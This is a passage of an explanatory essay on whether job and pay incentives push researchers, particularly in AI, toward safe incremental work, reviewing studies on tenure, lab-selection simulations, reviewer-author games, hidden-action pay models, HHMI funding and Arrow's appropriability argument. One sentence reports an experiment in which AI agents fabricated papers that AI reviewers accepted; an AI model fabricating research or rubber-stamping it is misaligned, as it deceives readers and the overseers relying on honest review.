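- A new consolidation links two known chemicals in the same cluster for the first time.
- A new bridge links two known chemicals in different clusters for the first time.
- A repeat consolidation returns to a known link within a cluster.
- A repeat bridge returns to a known link between clusters.

Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of links repeated known ones, 12.4 percent were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8 percent involved a new chemical. These proportions hardly changed, although the ratio of untried to known links rose from 22 to 188. Most untried links are surely pointless, but Foster and colleagues doubt that this explains why the proportions changed so little.

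Novel work got more citations. Articles that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. But novel projects are also more likely to fail and produce no article. Foster and colleagues calculated that, for a scientist who wants as many citations as possible, a new link is worth trying only if its chance of leading to an article is at least 76 percent (8.38 / 11.00) of a repeat project's chance. For a new chemical, the figure is 65 percent. If four in five repeat projects lead to an article, a new-link project would have to succeed 61 percent of the time and a new-chemical project 52 percent.

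Foster and colleagues think the real odds are worse than that, which would make repetition the better choice for a career that depends on citations. They have no direct evidence about the odds, though, because failed projects left no articles in the data.

By the same calculation, scientists take more risks than a pure careerist would. Foster and colleagues suggest that some do so in the hope of fame. They found that articles by the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry contained more jumps and more new consolidations than usual. Ambition can therefore push scientists towards risk or away from it, depending on whether they want a major prize or a secure job.

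The study covers a field quite unlike AI. Repeating a known link can also be valuable, for instance when doctors test an established drug on new patients. And because the study pools every article published each year, it can't show whether university scientists are more cautious than those at drug companies.

Researchers may also have a good reason to stay close to what they know. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far people move from their earlier work across millions of papers and patents, and found that the impact of new work falls steeply with distance. A professor who keeps to one subject may be avoiding work that would probably have less impact, rather than trying to please a tenure committee. The penalty also applies to inventors, so it is a poor explanation of why universities and companies differ.

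### Research before and after tenure

Tenure offers a natural test of whether fear for their jobs makes professors cautious. If it does, they should become bolder once they have tenure.

Tripodi and colleagues found that in the five years after tenure, about two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped an old one. Almost all continued at least one earlier line of work. Their papers also became more novel compared with science as a whole. The study is probably the best support for the claim that career pressure delays unusual work, because it compares the same people before and after the pressure eases.

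The citation results weigh against the critique. Papers in the top 5 percent by citations for their field and year were more common before tenure than after it, both in number and as a share of output. Professors also tended to write their most-cited paper before tenure, while among comparison groups of researchers off the tenure track, that paper fell at a random point in the career. If work done under pressure were mostly trivial, other people should not use it most. As with AI papers, novelty and citations moved in opposite directions.

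Some of the fall in citations may come from how universities select people for tenure. Researchers often get tenure because one paper did unusually well, and their next papers will tend to be more ordinary with or without tenure. The sample also includes only people who received tenure. It leaves out those who took risks early and lost their jobs, so the study can't show how many there are.

Tenure also doesn't protect a professor's students, who still need papers. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) cites the philosopher Adrian Currie's argument that cautious students may avoid risky labs, and that lab heads may avoid risk to protect the people who depend on them. A tenured professor who chooses a safe project for a student's sake is responding to the student's career incentives.

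### Caution without calculation

Caution could also spread through a field without anyone choosing it. O'Connor simulated 100 labs, each permanently cautious or permanently risk-taking. Cautious labs succeed in 80 percent of their projects and earn one unit of credit per success. Risk-taking labs succeed less often but earn 2 to 20 units per success, depending on the simulation. Each risk-taking lab has its own fixed chance of success, which is zero for roughly a quarter to a half of them.

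In each round, the labs do projects and accumulate credit. The program then picks a few labs at random and closes the oldest of them. It picks a few more, and the one with the most credit founds a new lab. The new lab represents a student who gets a job and works as the adviser did. O'Connor ran the simulation 1,000 times for each setting, with 1,000 rounds per run.

When each success was worth 10 units, risk-taking labs took over the field as often as cautious labs, even though they earned less on average (about 0.5 units a round against 0.8). This happened because only the labs with the most credit placed their students, and although most risk-takers did badly, the few best did better than any cautious lab. Stronger competition for jobs helped the risk-takers further. This goes against the common view that competition makes science timid, at least as far as selection is concerned, though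 competition could still make individuals more cautious.

The outcome changes if students can't repeat their adviser's success. A student of an economist who builds variations on a standard model can build more of them, but a student of Einstein can't count on finding another theory of relativity. O'Connor therefore varied how often a risk-taker's student inherited the adviser's chance of success rather than drawing a new one. With successes worth 7 units, cautious labs usually won when students drew new chances, and risk-takers did better as inheritance became more common. Selection therefore favours cautious labs under some conditions, including when success in risky research is hard to pass on to students.

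It's unclear which case AI resembles. Students inherit much of their adviser's chance of success if they leave with a tested codebase and a working approach to training models, but not if the adviser made a single lucky guess. O'Connor presents the model as a demonstration of what could happen. It omits the short deadlines young researchers face for publishing, which she notes might favour dependable projects.

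### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

Reviewers' habits shape what authors write, and what authors write affects how carefully reviewers can read. Liu and colleagues built a game to study this. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that write papers with little effort and AI systems that review them, but people can take either role in the game.

Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they design around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment, which means understanding and checking the important claims, and proxy assessment, which relies on cheap signs of quality. An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance times the value of an accepted paper, minus the cost of the work. In the illustration that Liu and colleagues use, an accepted paper is worth 1, exploratory work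 costs 0.2 and acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1. The payoffs are then:

| Author's strategy | Under careful review | Under proxy review |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |

If y is the share of reviews that are proxy assessments, the advantage of acceptance-oriented work over exploratory work is −0.1 + 0.4y, which is positive once y passes 0.25. Researchers therefore start to abandon exploratory work while three-quarters of reviews are still careful, because acceptance-oriented papers take less effort to produce.

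Reviewers face a similar comparison. Proxy assessment saves them more time when there is more to review. If x is the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work, the advantage of proxy assessment is −0.2 + 0.4x, so reviewers switch to it once more than half of authors do such work.

The game has two stable outcomes because each group's best choice depends on the other's. When nearly all reviewers read carefully, authors do better by exploring, which keeps the load manageable and lets reviewers continue to read carefully. If nearly all of them skim, authors do better by writing low-effort papers aimed at acceptance, and the volume of those papers makes skimming the sensible response. Two stable outcomes exist whenever both groups' preferences reverse in this way. From a mixed starting point, the result depends on the initial mix and how fast each side adapts. Of 1,681 starting points that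 Liu and colleagues tested with both sides adapting at the same speed, 532 ended in careful review.

A conference might not notice whether the scientific value per submission had fallen or risen, because in the illustration it accepts 65 percent of papers either way. If an acceptance-oriented paper has 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. If it has 1.2 times the value, the value per submission rises to 0.78.

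The careful outcome is no longer stable if authors can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time that one exploratory paper takes, because each author then earns 0.70 from the two papers under careful review, against 0.45 for exploring. A submission cap like arXiv's directly limits this extra output, but two papers a month is too high a limit to affect most researchers.

The game also assumes that careful reviewers prefer exploratory work, accepting 65 percent of it and 45 percent of the rest. Boudreau and colleagues found closer to the opposite for the most novel proposals. If careful reviewers accepted only half of the exploratory papers, exploring would yield 0.30 and acceptance-oriented work 0.35, so authors would choose acceptance-oriented work however careful the reviewers were.

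Liu and colleagues chose these numbers to show how the mechanism works, not from measurements, and they describe the model as a warning rather than a forecast for any particular conference. They support one assumption by citing an experiment in which AI reviewing systems accepted up to 82 percent of papers that other AI agents had fabricated. ICLR now runs detectors on every review and alerts area chairs when two detectors classify the entire review as AI-written, so proxy assessment is at least a practical concern. However, researchers at companies submit to the same conferences, and the model applies to them too whenever their standing depends on acceptances.

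### Whether the work is incremental, and whether that is bad

The critique's conclusion is hard to reconcile with Liang and colleagues' finding that academic papers are more novel than company papers. A supporter can still make the weaker claim that academics would do bolder work if they needed fewer papers. The tenure results fit this claim quite well, but the weaker claim no longer explains why companies' work gets more attention.

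Another reply is that incremental work has been very successful. A reader who commented on Milanfar's essay pointed out that recent progress in AI came largely from scaling up fairly simple ideas, and from thousands of people trying small variations on architectures, training schedules and data. Much of this happened in companies. This suggests that the size of each improvement matters less than whether the improvements add up, and a company can combine a hundred of them in one model, which separate papers can't do.

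The comparison with speech recognition supports the opposite view. Another comment recalled that researchers in that field spent years refining systems based on hidden Markov models, an older statistical method, and tuned them so thoroughly that a good new idea couldn't beat them. Neural networks later replaced these systems. A field can therefore make steady, measurable progress on a method that will later be replaced, and its researchers have no easy way to tell.

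Raffel provides evidence that many small steps in AI don't add up to lasting progress. He and his colleagues found that most published modifications to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, gave no benefit in a new implementation. Two that did help were mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each input, and SwiGLU, a change to the network's internal calculations. Raffel attributes the failures to deep learning's sensitivity to trivial details, and advises testing new methods on many models and in many codebases. Such testing is hard for a student who needs to publish another paper soon, so career pressure could be making the problem worse.

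Raffel, who rejects usefulness to companies as the standard, adds that most people who use machine learning work at a small scale, so a method that helps only at that scale still helps most users. Small budgets also sometimes force researchers to invent methods that later work at a large scale. Some of his own recent work is on the risks of AI, which companies may not want studied. This is a good answer to people who call academic work irrelevant, but a weaker one to the careerist critique, because a paper unrelated to any company's products can still be a small, safe step that its author took for the sake of a job.

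### Motives and outcomes

Calling researchers careerist is a claim about their motives, and much of the evidence doesn't show what those are. In O'Connor's model, cautious labs can take over a field even though no lab ever makes a decision. Hill and colleagues describe a reason for caution that an entirely selfless scientist would share. Milanfar complains as sharply as anyone, but declines to blame people for responding rationally to rewards. The tenure study comes closest to showing a motive, since professors who turn to new topics once their jobs are safe were presumably interested in something similar before. But that motive is the wish to stay employed, which is hardly discreditable.

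The psychologist Tal Yarkoni is less forgiving of researchers who cut corners and blame "the incentives". In an essay, he argues that people seldom know that honest practice would hurt their careers, and that the effect is usually smaller than they imagine. He guesses that cutting corners might raise a student's chance of a permanent academic job from 7 to 11 percent, not from 3 to 80. Most doctoral students will leave academia whatever they do, he argues, so they may as well do the work properly while they are there.

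Yarkoni criticizes misleading research, and choosing a modest topic isn't dishonest, so his criticism doesn't apply to a student who picks a safe project. His point about the size of the incentive still applies, and suggests that students have more freedom to try something hard than they think. But an increase from 7 to 11 percent improves a student's chance of getting the job by more than half. Over several rounds of hiring, an advantage of that size could change who runs the labs even if most individuals ignored it.

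How to encourage riskier research depends on whether caution comes from motives or selection. If professors are cautious because they fear for their jobs, longer contracts should make them bolder. If instead cautious labs train more of the people who go on to run labs, longer contracts would do much less, and a funder would do better to support the students of risk-takers through their first few years as independent researchers.

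## Why paying for results can discourage risk

A tenure committee that cannot see how hard a researcher worked cannot tell a bold failure from idleness. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this problem, called hidden action, could make research too cautious even if nobody on the committee were timid or foolish.

### Risk and effort in the model

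In Gross and Bergstrom's model, each researcher does one project and privately chooses its scientific risk, r, and how much effort to put in, e, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk is the chance that the project yields nothing publishable even if the researcher works as hard as possible. More effort improves the odds of a good result, and a researcher who makes no effort always ends up with nothing.

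A project's outcome has scientific value v, which is 0 if the result is unpublishable. Riskier projects fail more often, but their successes are worth more on average. So up to a point, a community that takes more risk produces more scientific value.

The reward for an outcome of value v is w(v). It includes money, jobs and prestige. Researchers are risk-averse about their livelihoods, so a reward twice as large is worth less than twice as much to them. If u(w) is the utility of a reward and c(e) is the cost of effort to the researcher, each researcher chooses r and e to maximise

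average u(w(v)) − c(e).

A bold project is no more tiring than a safe one here, so the researcher has no direct reason to avoid risk. But pay, w, depends only on the result, v, so a researcher gets nothing for working hard or trying something bold unless it shows in the result.

The scientific community sets w, the value of a publication, because academics sit on the committees and panels that decide it. In the model, the community chooses w to make its members as well off as possible. It can't hand out more than the public gives it, and the public gives more when scientists produce more.

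Colleagues can see how hard a scientist works, but Gross and Bergstrom argue that university supervisors mostly reward researchers according to their standing in the wider field, where people see only their publications. They exclude very large projects, such as those in high-energy physics, where so many people have to coordinate that everyone can see how hard the others work.

### A worked example

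Suppose a researcher can choose between two projects. Their reward equals the value of the result, and their utility is the square root of the reward.

| Project | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Average value | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Risky | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The risky project succeeds a third as often as the safe one, but its success is worth four times as much, so its expected value to science is a third higher. The researcher still prefers the safe project because the larger success brings only twice the utility, which makes the expected utility 0.9 for the safe project and 0.6 for the risky one. Foster and colleagues' break-even figures for biomedical chemists left out this risk aversion, because they assumed a scientist who cares only about average citations. Including it makes repetition more attractive than it is in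 their calculation.

One remedy is to pay researchers something when a project fails. If that payment is 0.25, which has a utility of 0.5, the safe project has an expected utility of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the risky one has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95. A larger payment for failure would make the researcher prefer the risky project.

But a researcher who does no work always fails, and now gets 0.5 anyway. Working is worthwhile only if the effort costs no more than 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45. Before the change, a researcher on the safe project would have worked at any cost up to 0.9. If effort costs 0.5, the community can pay at most about 0.2 for failure before idling becomes the better choice, and at that level researchers still prefer the safe project.

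Paying researchers who end up with nothing can encourage idling even when most failures are honest. Suppose a tenth of researchers idle and the rest divide equally between a risky project and a safe one. Of those who end up with nothing, about 68 percent took the risky project, 22 percent idled and 10 percent were unlucky with the safe one. The committee can't tell these groups apart, so a more generous payment would also go to idlers and lead more people to idle.

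The other remedy is a bigger prize. If the risky success pays 9 instead of 4, its average utility is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9, which again matches the safe project. Idlers gain nothing from this. But seven in ten researchers who take the risky project still get nothing, and on average the prizes cost 2.7 per researcher for work worth 1.2.

A community whose income depends on its output can't afford that. It could instead cut the reward for safe results. If a safe success paid less than about 0.44, everyone would choose the risky project, and output would rise from 0.9 to 1.2 per researcher, but the researchers' average utility would fall from 0.9 to 0.6.

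### What scientists would choose for themselves

Gross and Bergstrom find the same conflict in a model where researchers can choose any level of risk, r. In their numerical example, a hard-working researcher gets a publishable result with probability 1 − r, and that result has an average value of r. The researcher's average output is therefore r(1 − r), which is highest at r = 0.5, where it equals 0.25.

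An imaginary planner who cares mainly about scientific output would set large rewards for major discoveries and small ones for minor discoveries, which would lead researchers to choose r = 0.5. The community prefers to spread the rewards more evenly. Its members then take less risk and work less hard, but they are better off than under the planner. Output falls to about 0.203, roughly a fifth below the maximum.

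Gross and Bergstrom prove that, under mild technical conditions, risk-taking always falls below the most productive level when effort affects only the chance of getting a publishable result. When effort also affects how good the result is, they have no proof, but a second numerical example shows the same pattern and they have found no counterexample.

If this argument is right, some of the behaviour that critics call careerist is a compromise that researchers would support. It would also explain why funders set up programmes for risky research but still ask applicants what their last grant produced. Asking is reasonable if results are the funder's only evidence of effort.

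The worked example's largest simplification is that each researcher does a single project. People who do several can offset failures with successes. Suppose the researcher's reward depends instead on the total value of several independent projects. Two safe projects are still better than two risky ones, 1.33 to 1.09. With four projects the options are almost equal, and with five the risky ones are better, 2.18 to 2.11. A doctoral student with time for two or three projects should therefore be more cautious than a professor whose lab runs ten, even if both dislike risk equally.

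Gross and Bergstrom also assume that all researchers are alike. In reality, some are bolder or more capable than others, and they know this about themselves before anyone else does. Gross and Bergstrom expect this to make the reward problem harder, though they haven't modelled it.

### An employer who can see effort

The conflict disappears if the employer can see how much effort people make. The employer can then pay those who work hard the same amount whatever the result, because failure is no longer evidence of idleness. Gross and Bergstrom call this full insurance. The employer doesn't need to see how risky the project is, because someone on a fixed salary has no financial reason to avoid risk.

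In the worked example, an employer could offer a salary of 1 to anyone who works properly on the risky project. The researcher's utility would be 1, compared with 0.9 from doing the safe project and being paid by results. The employer would keep an average of 0.2 per project. Both sides would gain, and the project with the higher average value would go ahead.

This gives companies a potential advantage over universities, because a manager sees the work and helps set the reward, while a doctoral adviser sees the work but can't decide the student's next job. A company can also act like the planner, because its executives can set bonuses without asking the researchers to agree.

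A company that can see its researchers' effort could take more risk than a university, but only if it chooses to reward that effort even when projects fail. It could instead tie bonuses to successful products, or lay off a team whose project failed even though everyone on it worked well. Bell Labs is the usual example of a company that chose to protect its researchers. This kind of protection doesn't extend to the projects themselves.

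The insurance is weaker if researchers expect to leave. Someone who hopes to move to another company or back to a university needs achievements that outsiders can recognise, so they are partly in the same position as an academic, whatever their current manager thinks.

Universities have a partial substitute in Registered Reports, where a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study even if the result is disappointing. Gross and Bergstrom point out that reviewers must approve the idea in advance, which may exclude projects that most experts doubt. They also note that the format suits clinical trials better than theory. It is probably a poor fit for the training method from the earlier example too, since a student developing a new method usually changes the plan every few weeks.

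### Early failure and later success

Gross and Bergstrom consider a single payment after a single project. Most research careers involve trying something, learning from it and trying again, so the timing of rewards also matters. Manso (2011) studied this in *Motivating Innovation* with a two-period model. In each period a worker can shirk, use a familiar method (exploitation) or try a new one (exploration). The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, the worker has good reason to think it is better than the familiar one.

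Suppose the familiar method succeeds 50 percent of the time. The new method has a 40 percent chance of working on the first attempt, and if it works, its estimated chance of working again rises to 80 percent. A worker who tries it and fails goes back to the familiar method.

Using the familiar method twice gives one success on average. Trying the new one first gives 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5), or 1.02. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but trying it is slightly better overall because the worker can use what they learn in the second period. The advantage grows if there are more periods in which to use the discovery, or if a whole team can adopt it.

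If the employer dismisses anyone who fails in the first period, the familiar method gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.75 successes on average, while exploring gives 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8), or 0.72. Exploring is no longer the better choice. The worker in this example cares only about the average, so the threat of dismissal can discourage exploration even among people who don't mind risk.

If the employer instead pays only for second-period success and dismisses nobody, exploring yields an average of 0.62 paid successes, compared with 0.5 for the familiar method. This illustrates Manso's main result, that the best way to motivate exploration is to tolerate or even reward early failure and to pay well for long-run success.

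The order of successes and failures matters as well as the total. The chances of each sequence in the example are:

| Outcome in the two periods | Familiar method | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Success, then failure | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Failure, then success | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Failure, then failure | 0.25 | 0.30 |

In Manso's model, success followed by failure is the clearest sign that a worker stuck with the old method, and even two failures are better evidence of exploration. A worker who succeeds and then fails should therefore earn less than one who fails and then succeeds, and can even earn less than one who fails twice. The employer can't pay too much for two failures, though, because a worker who shirks would usually fail twice too.

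The threat of dismissal stops people from shirking but also pushes them towards familiar methods, so whether it helps or hurts exploration depends on which effect is larger. Workers also have little reason to explore if they expect their employer to drop a long-term pay plan after a bad year. They need prompt feedback as well, so that they know when to abandon a bad idea.

Manso applies his ideas mostly to company executives. He suggests severance pay and share options that can't be cashed in for years. Academic tenure gives professors similar protection, but only after the early years, when failure harms them most.

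### Experiments on pay

The evidence on these predictions comes mainly from laboratory experiments with students and from studies of biomedical scientists, and none of it is about AI research. An AI experiment can take days while a biology experiment takes months, so an AI researcher may be able to fail and recover several times before anyone reviews the work.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory at Harvard Business School. Participants ran a computer-simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round they chose the stand's location and the lemonade's price, recipe and colour, from more than six million possible combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The most profitable location was the school, but moving there raised profits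 only if the participant also changed the price and the recipe.

Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to different pay schemes. Some got a fixed wage, some got half of all their profits, and some got half of the profits from the last ten rounds only. The last scheme tolerates early failure and rewards later success, as Manso recommends. They tested two variations on it as well. In one, the experiment ended after ten rounds for anyone whose profits were below a threshold. In the other, people who were cut off in this way got a payment in compensation. These are the shares who were at the school by the end:

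| Pay scheme | Found the best location |
|---|---|
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| The same, with a threat of termination and compensation | 65% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds, with a threat of termination | 45% |

People paid for all their profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. In the first ten rounds they tried another location about half the time, while people paid only for later profits did so 82 percent of the time. Among those paid for all their profits, the more risk-averse people did worse than the others, as the worked example would suggest.

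People on a fixed wage had nothing to lose by exploring, but they explored less systematically than those paid for later profits. Only 55 percent kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of the other group. This is a mild form of shirking, and a company that pays researchers a flat salary without looking at their work might see something similar.

The threat of termination was harmful partly because participants could reach Ederer and Manso's threshold without exploring, so they could reliably avoid termination by playing it safe. A threshold that nobody could reach with the old recipe might have encouraged people to explore. Similarly, a company might encourage exploration by demanding results its existing methods couldn't deliver.

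Running a lemonade stand for an hour is also very different from a research career. The participants earned about $24 each, and they knew that a better strategy might exist, which researchers often don't. The three main groups had only about 50 people each. *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, 2025) is a registered plan to repeat the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed the study as ongoing in March 2026.

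Another experiment tested whether raising the prize would encourage risk-taking. Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2020), in *The Risk of Caution*, asked 191 business and finance master's students to act as the head of a company's research division and choose which projects to fund. The students saw scores from seven expert reviewers for each project, and knew that projects on which the reviewers disagreed tended to have more variable outcomes, both good and bad. Only the students with the best total scores won prizes: $25 for the top quarter, and $100 for the top tenth.

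When two projects have the same average score, the more variable one is the better choice under these rules, because a bad result carries no penalty and a very good one may win a prize. The students nevertheless chose the less variable project 75 percent of the time. When Carson and colleagues displayed the variance next to the scores, the students became more cautious, and many were willing to accept a lower average score to avoid a variable project. They were also more cautious when their budgets were small.

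Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this, because the students had nothing to lose. They may have treated disagreement among reviewers as a sign of a bad project, or misunderstood the odds. Either way, large prizes may not work as well as the model implies. The experiment is especially relevant to companies because the students were playing research managers. Even a company that can see its researchers' effort and insure them fully may end up with safe projects because its managers dislike uncertain ones. Students who were more willing to gamble with their own money chose more variable projects, so it may matter a good deal whom a company promotes.

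### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence from working scientists is about the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American institute that funds selected biomedical researchers at their own universities without requiring a detailed project. Appointments lasted several years, the first review was fairly lenient, and investigators who failed a review received reduced funding for a period while they looked for other support. The usual alternative is a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. NIH grants pay for a specified project, and renewal depends partly on its results.

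*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The study gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed.

The HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. The keywords on their papers became more novel, and a wider range of journals cited them.

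This is what Manso's theory predicts if HHMI's tolerance of failure led people to take more risks. Azoulay and colleagues emphasise the flops, because a programme that only picked brilliant people would not be expected to produce more of them.

The increase in flops seems less telling than that, if the estimates are comparable. A group that publishes 39 percent more papers of every kind would publish about 39 percent more flops, and the actual increase was 35 percent. The number of great successes rose much faster than total output.

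The more serious objection is that the two groups differed from the start. The science blog Nintil points out that before their appointments, the HHMI scientists already had, on average, 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1 percent as the comparison group. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65, so most of the final gap existed before HHMI funded them.

Weighting can correct for this only if the data include whatever HHMI was looking for. Azoulay and colleagues modeled who got an appointment using publications, grants, career age and similar data, which explained about 16 percent of the variation. HHMI also interviewed candidates, and its judges may have noticed promise that a publication record doesn't show. Nintil compares this to choosing among investment funds with equally good records, where some managers are skilled and others have been lucky, and only the skilled ones keep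 doing well. If HHMI could spot the skilled scientists, they would have outperformed the comparison group even without its funding rules.

The size of the effect also depends on the method. The 96 percent figure comes from a technique that Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment. Their alternative estimate of 43 percent is still large, but the alternative provides weaker evidence that the work became more novel, and the change in the age of the keywords was only about 0.03 years.

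Azoulay and colleagues point out that the two groups' topics were about equally novel before the appointments, which makes it less likely that HHMI chose people who were about to branch out. They also note that scientists couldn't apply for an appointment at the time, because universities nominated candidates. Nintil replies that universities probably knew what HHMI liked and nominated accordingly.

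Even if the appointments caused the improvement, tolerance for failure may not have been the reason. HHMI scientists also got generous funding, more freedom over their topics and a prestigious title. Any of these could help a lab do better work or attract better students.

NIH has a similar programme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which lets selected scientists pursue a broad idea for five years. Nintil describes an evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006, in which 94 experts rated 1,923 papers by the winners and several comparison groups. The winners' papers did about as well as those of HHMI scientists and better than those of the award's finalists, whose papers did better than those of scientists with ordinary grants. The finalists are a useful comparison because they also reached the last round, but their earlier records were somewhat weaker than the winners'.

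The award looks less impressive per dollar, because ordinary NIH grants of the same total cost would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more citations in total. The winners did better among the most-cited papers, so the choice depends on whether a funder wants a lot of useful work or a few exceptional results. An earlier evaluation found that 80 percent of the unsuccessful applicants it followed went on to pursue at least part of their idea with other money or none, so conventional funding had evidently not prevented all of that work.

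### Renewing risky grants

Newer evidence comes from ordinary NIH grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015 and asked whether scientists who had taken more risk were less likely to get their grants renewed. They measured risk in four ways, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth:

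| Measure of risk | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Papers that were either great successes or failures | 9.5 |
| Papers that disrupted earlier work | 11.1 |
| A move away from the scientist's previous research | 6.9 |
| A topic unlike those of others in the field | 4.0 |

These differences are substantial because fewer than half of the grants in the comparison were renewed. The penalty for risk was larger for inexperienced scientists and in newer areas of research. It may also be too large, because the riskier grants that were renewed went on to produce papers that patents cited more often.

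Novelty itself was associated with higher grant renewal rates, whereas Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. The two results may be compatible, because reviewers deciding on a renewal can see the results of the first grant.

Azoulay and Greenblatt compared existing grants, so the scientists who took more risk could have differed in other ways. They also judged risk partly from what the first grant produced. A grant with several failed papers counts as risky, although the cause may have been poor work. The reviewers who refused to renew such grants had the same difficulty telling risk from poor work. The sample omits proposals that NIH never funded, so the full penalty for risk is probably larger than they measured.

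Some evidence also comes from companies. Manso cites studies that found more innovation at firms where laws made dismissal harder and at companies whose venture capitalists tolerated failure. He also cites evidence that managers in conglomerates avoid novel projects because headquarters might move their resources elsewhere. These studies rely on naturally occurring differences between firms, and Ederer and Manso caution that such differences may not be accidental. For example, investors who tolerate failure may attract more inventive founders.

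## The argument that companies tolerate fewer failures

An employer who can see how hard people work can forgive an honest failure, but a company must also decide whether research is worth paying for at all. That depends partly on appropriability, which is how much of the gain from a discovery the organisation that funded it can keep. Companies can often keep very little of the gain from basic research, which aims more at understanding than at a particular product.

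### Who gains from a discovery

Du Pont, the American chemical company, began basic research on the structure of large molecules in 1927 under the chemist Wallace Carothers. According to Time's *$5 Billion Investment in Abundance*, an article from the 1950s, it then took five years and $27 million of applied research to turn his findings into nylon. European scientists used the same findings to develop other synthetic fibres, and Du Pont had to buy the rights to manufacture Dacron from European companies.

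Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why companies struggle to charge everyone who benefits from their discoveries. Information costs little to copy, so anyone who buys it can pass it on. A buyer also can't tell what a discovery is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Patents solve only part of the problem. Suppose a company finds, after long tests, that a certain metal withstands great heat. The tests benefit everyone who uses the metal for that reason, as well as any inventor who decides to test similar metals, and no patent system could trace and charge them all.

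The problem is worst for basic research, because its results are mostly useful for doing more research. Arrow argued that such work has commercial value to a company only if other companies can't use it, and that keeping it from them slows invention overall. He concluded that private companies will invest too little in research, and that the more basic the research, the greater the shortfall will be. In *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Academies reviewed the theoretical objections to this view and reaffirmed the presumption that research gets too little money without government support.

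The economist Richard Nelson had reached a similar conclusion in a 1959 paper, adding that a company with many kinds of products is more likely to have a use for an unexpected finding. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of that paper but thought he had been wrong to assume that basic researchers take little interest in applications. In fields such as computer science, much of the search for deep understanding starts from a practical problem. This makes the argument a little weaker for AI, where a company can often see how it could use a basic result.

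AI companies still seem to keep rather little of what they discover. Google researchers invented the Transformer, but newer companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic led in building chatbots on it. Arrow noted that employees who change jobs take information with them, and AI researchers change jobs often. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies that hire from the same small pool of people and struggle to keep them even when they offer enormous pay and vast computing resources.

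### Competition and monopoly

The counter-argument is usually that competition makes companies impatient. Arrow thought competition was better for invention than monopoly, because a new invention would partly replace the profits a monopolist already earns.

Suppose a product costs 60 to make, and the number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price. Under competition, the price is 60 and customers buy 40 units. A monopolist would charge 80, sell 20 units and earn 400. An inventor finds a way to cut the cost to either 50 or 10. In a competitive industry, the inventor can charge every producer a royalty. The table shows what the invention earns in each case, and what it would be worth to everyone if producers sold at the new cost.

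| Invention | Earnings from royalties under competition | Extra profit for a monopolist | Benefit if sold at the new cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts cost from 60 to 50 | 400 | 225 | 450 |
| Cuts cost from 60 to 10 | 2,025 | 1,625 | 3,250 |

The monopolist gains less from either invention than an inventor in a competitive industry does, although the relative gap is smaller for the major one. The competitive inventor captures about 89 percent of the possible benefit from the minor invention but only 62 percent from the major one. Arrow tentatively interpreted such results as a bias against major inventions.

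The example assumes that the inventor can collect royalties from everyone, an assumption Arrow made to keep the two problems apart. If rivals could copy the method for free, the inventor in the competitive industry would earn no royalties, while the monopolist would still gain 225 or 1,625. Nelson's 1959 paper therefore treated monopolists as better placed to pay for basic research, since they can hold on to a finding until they have a use for it. Frontier labs are closer to Nelson's case because they compete hard and can't easily charge one another for a good idea about training models.

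### Why some companies pay for it anyway

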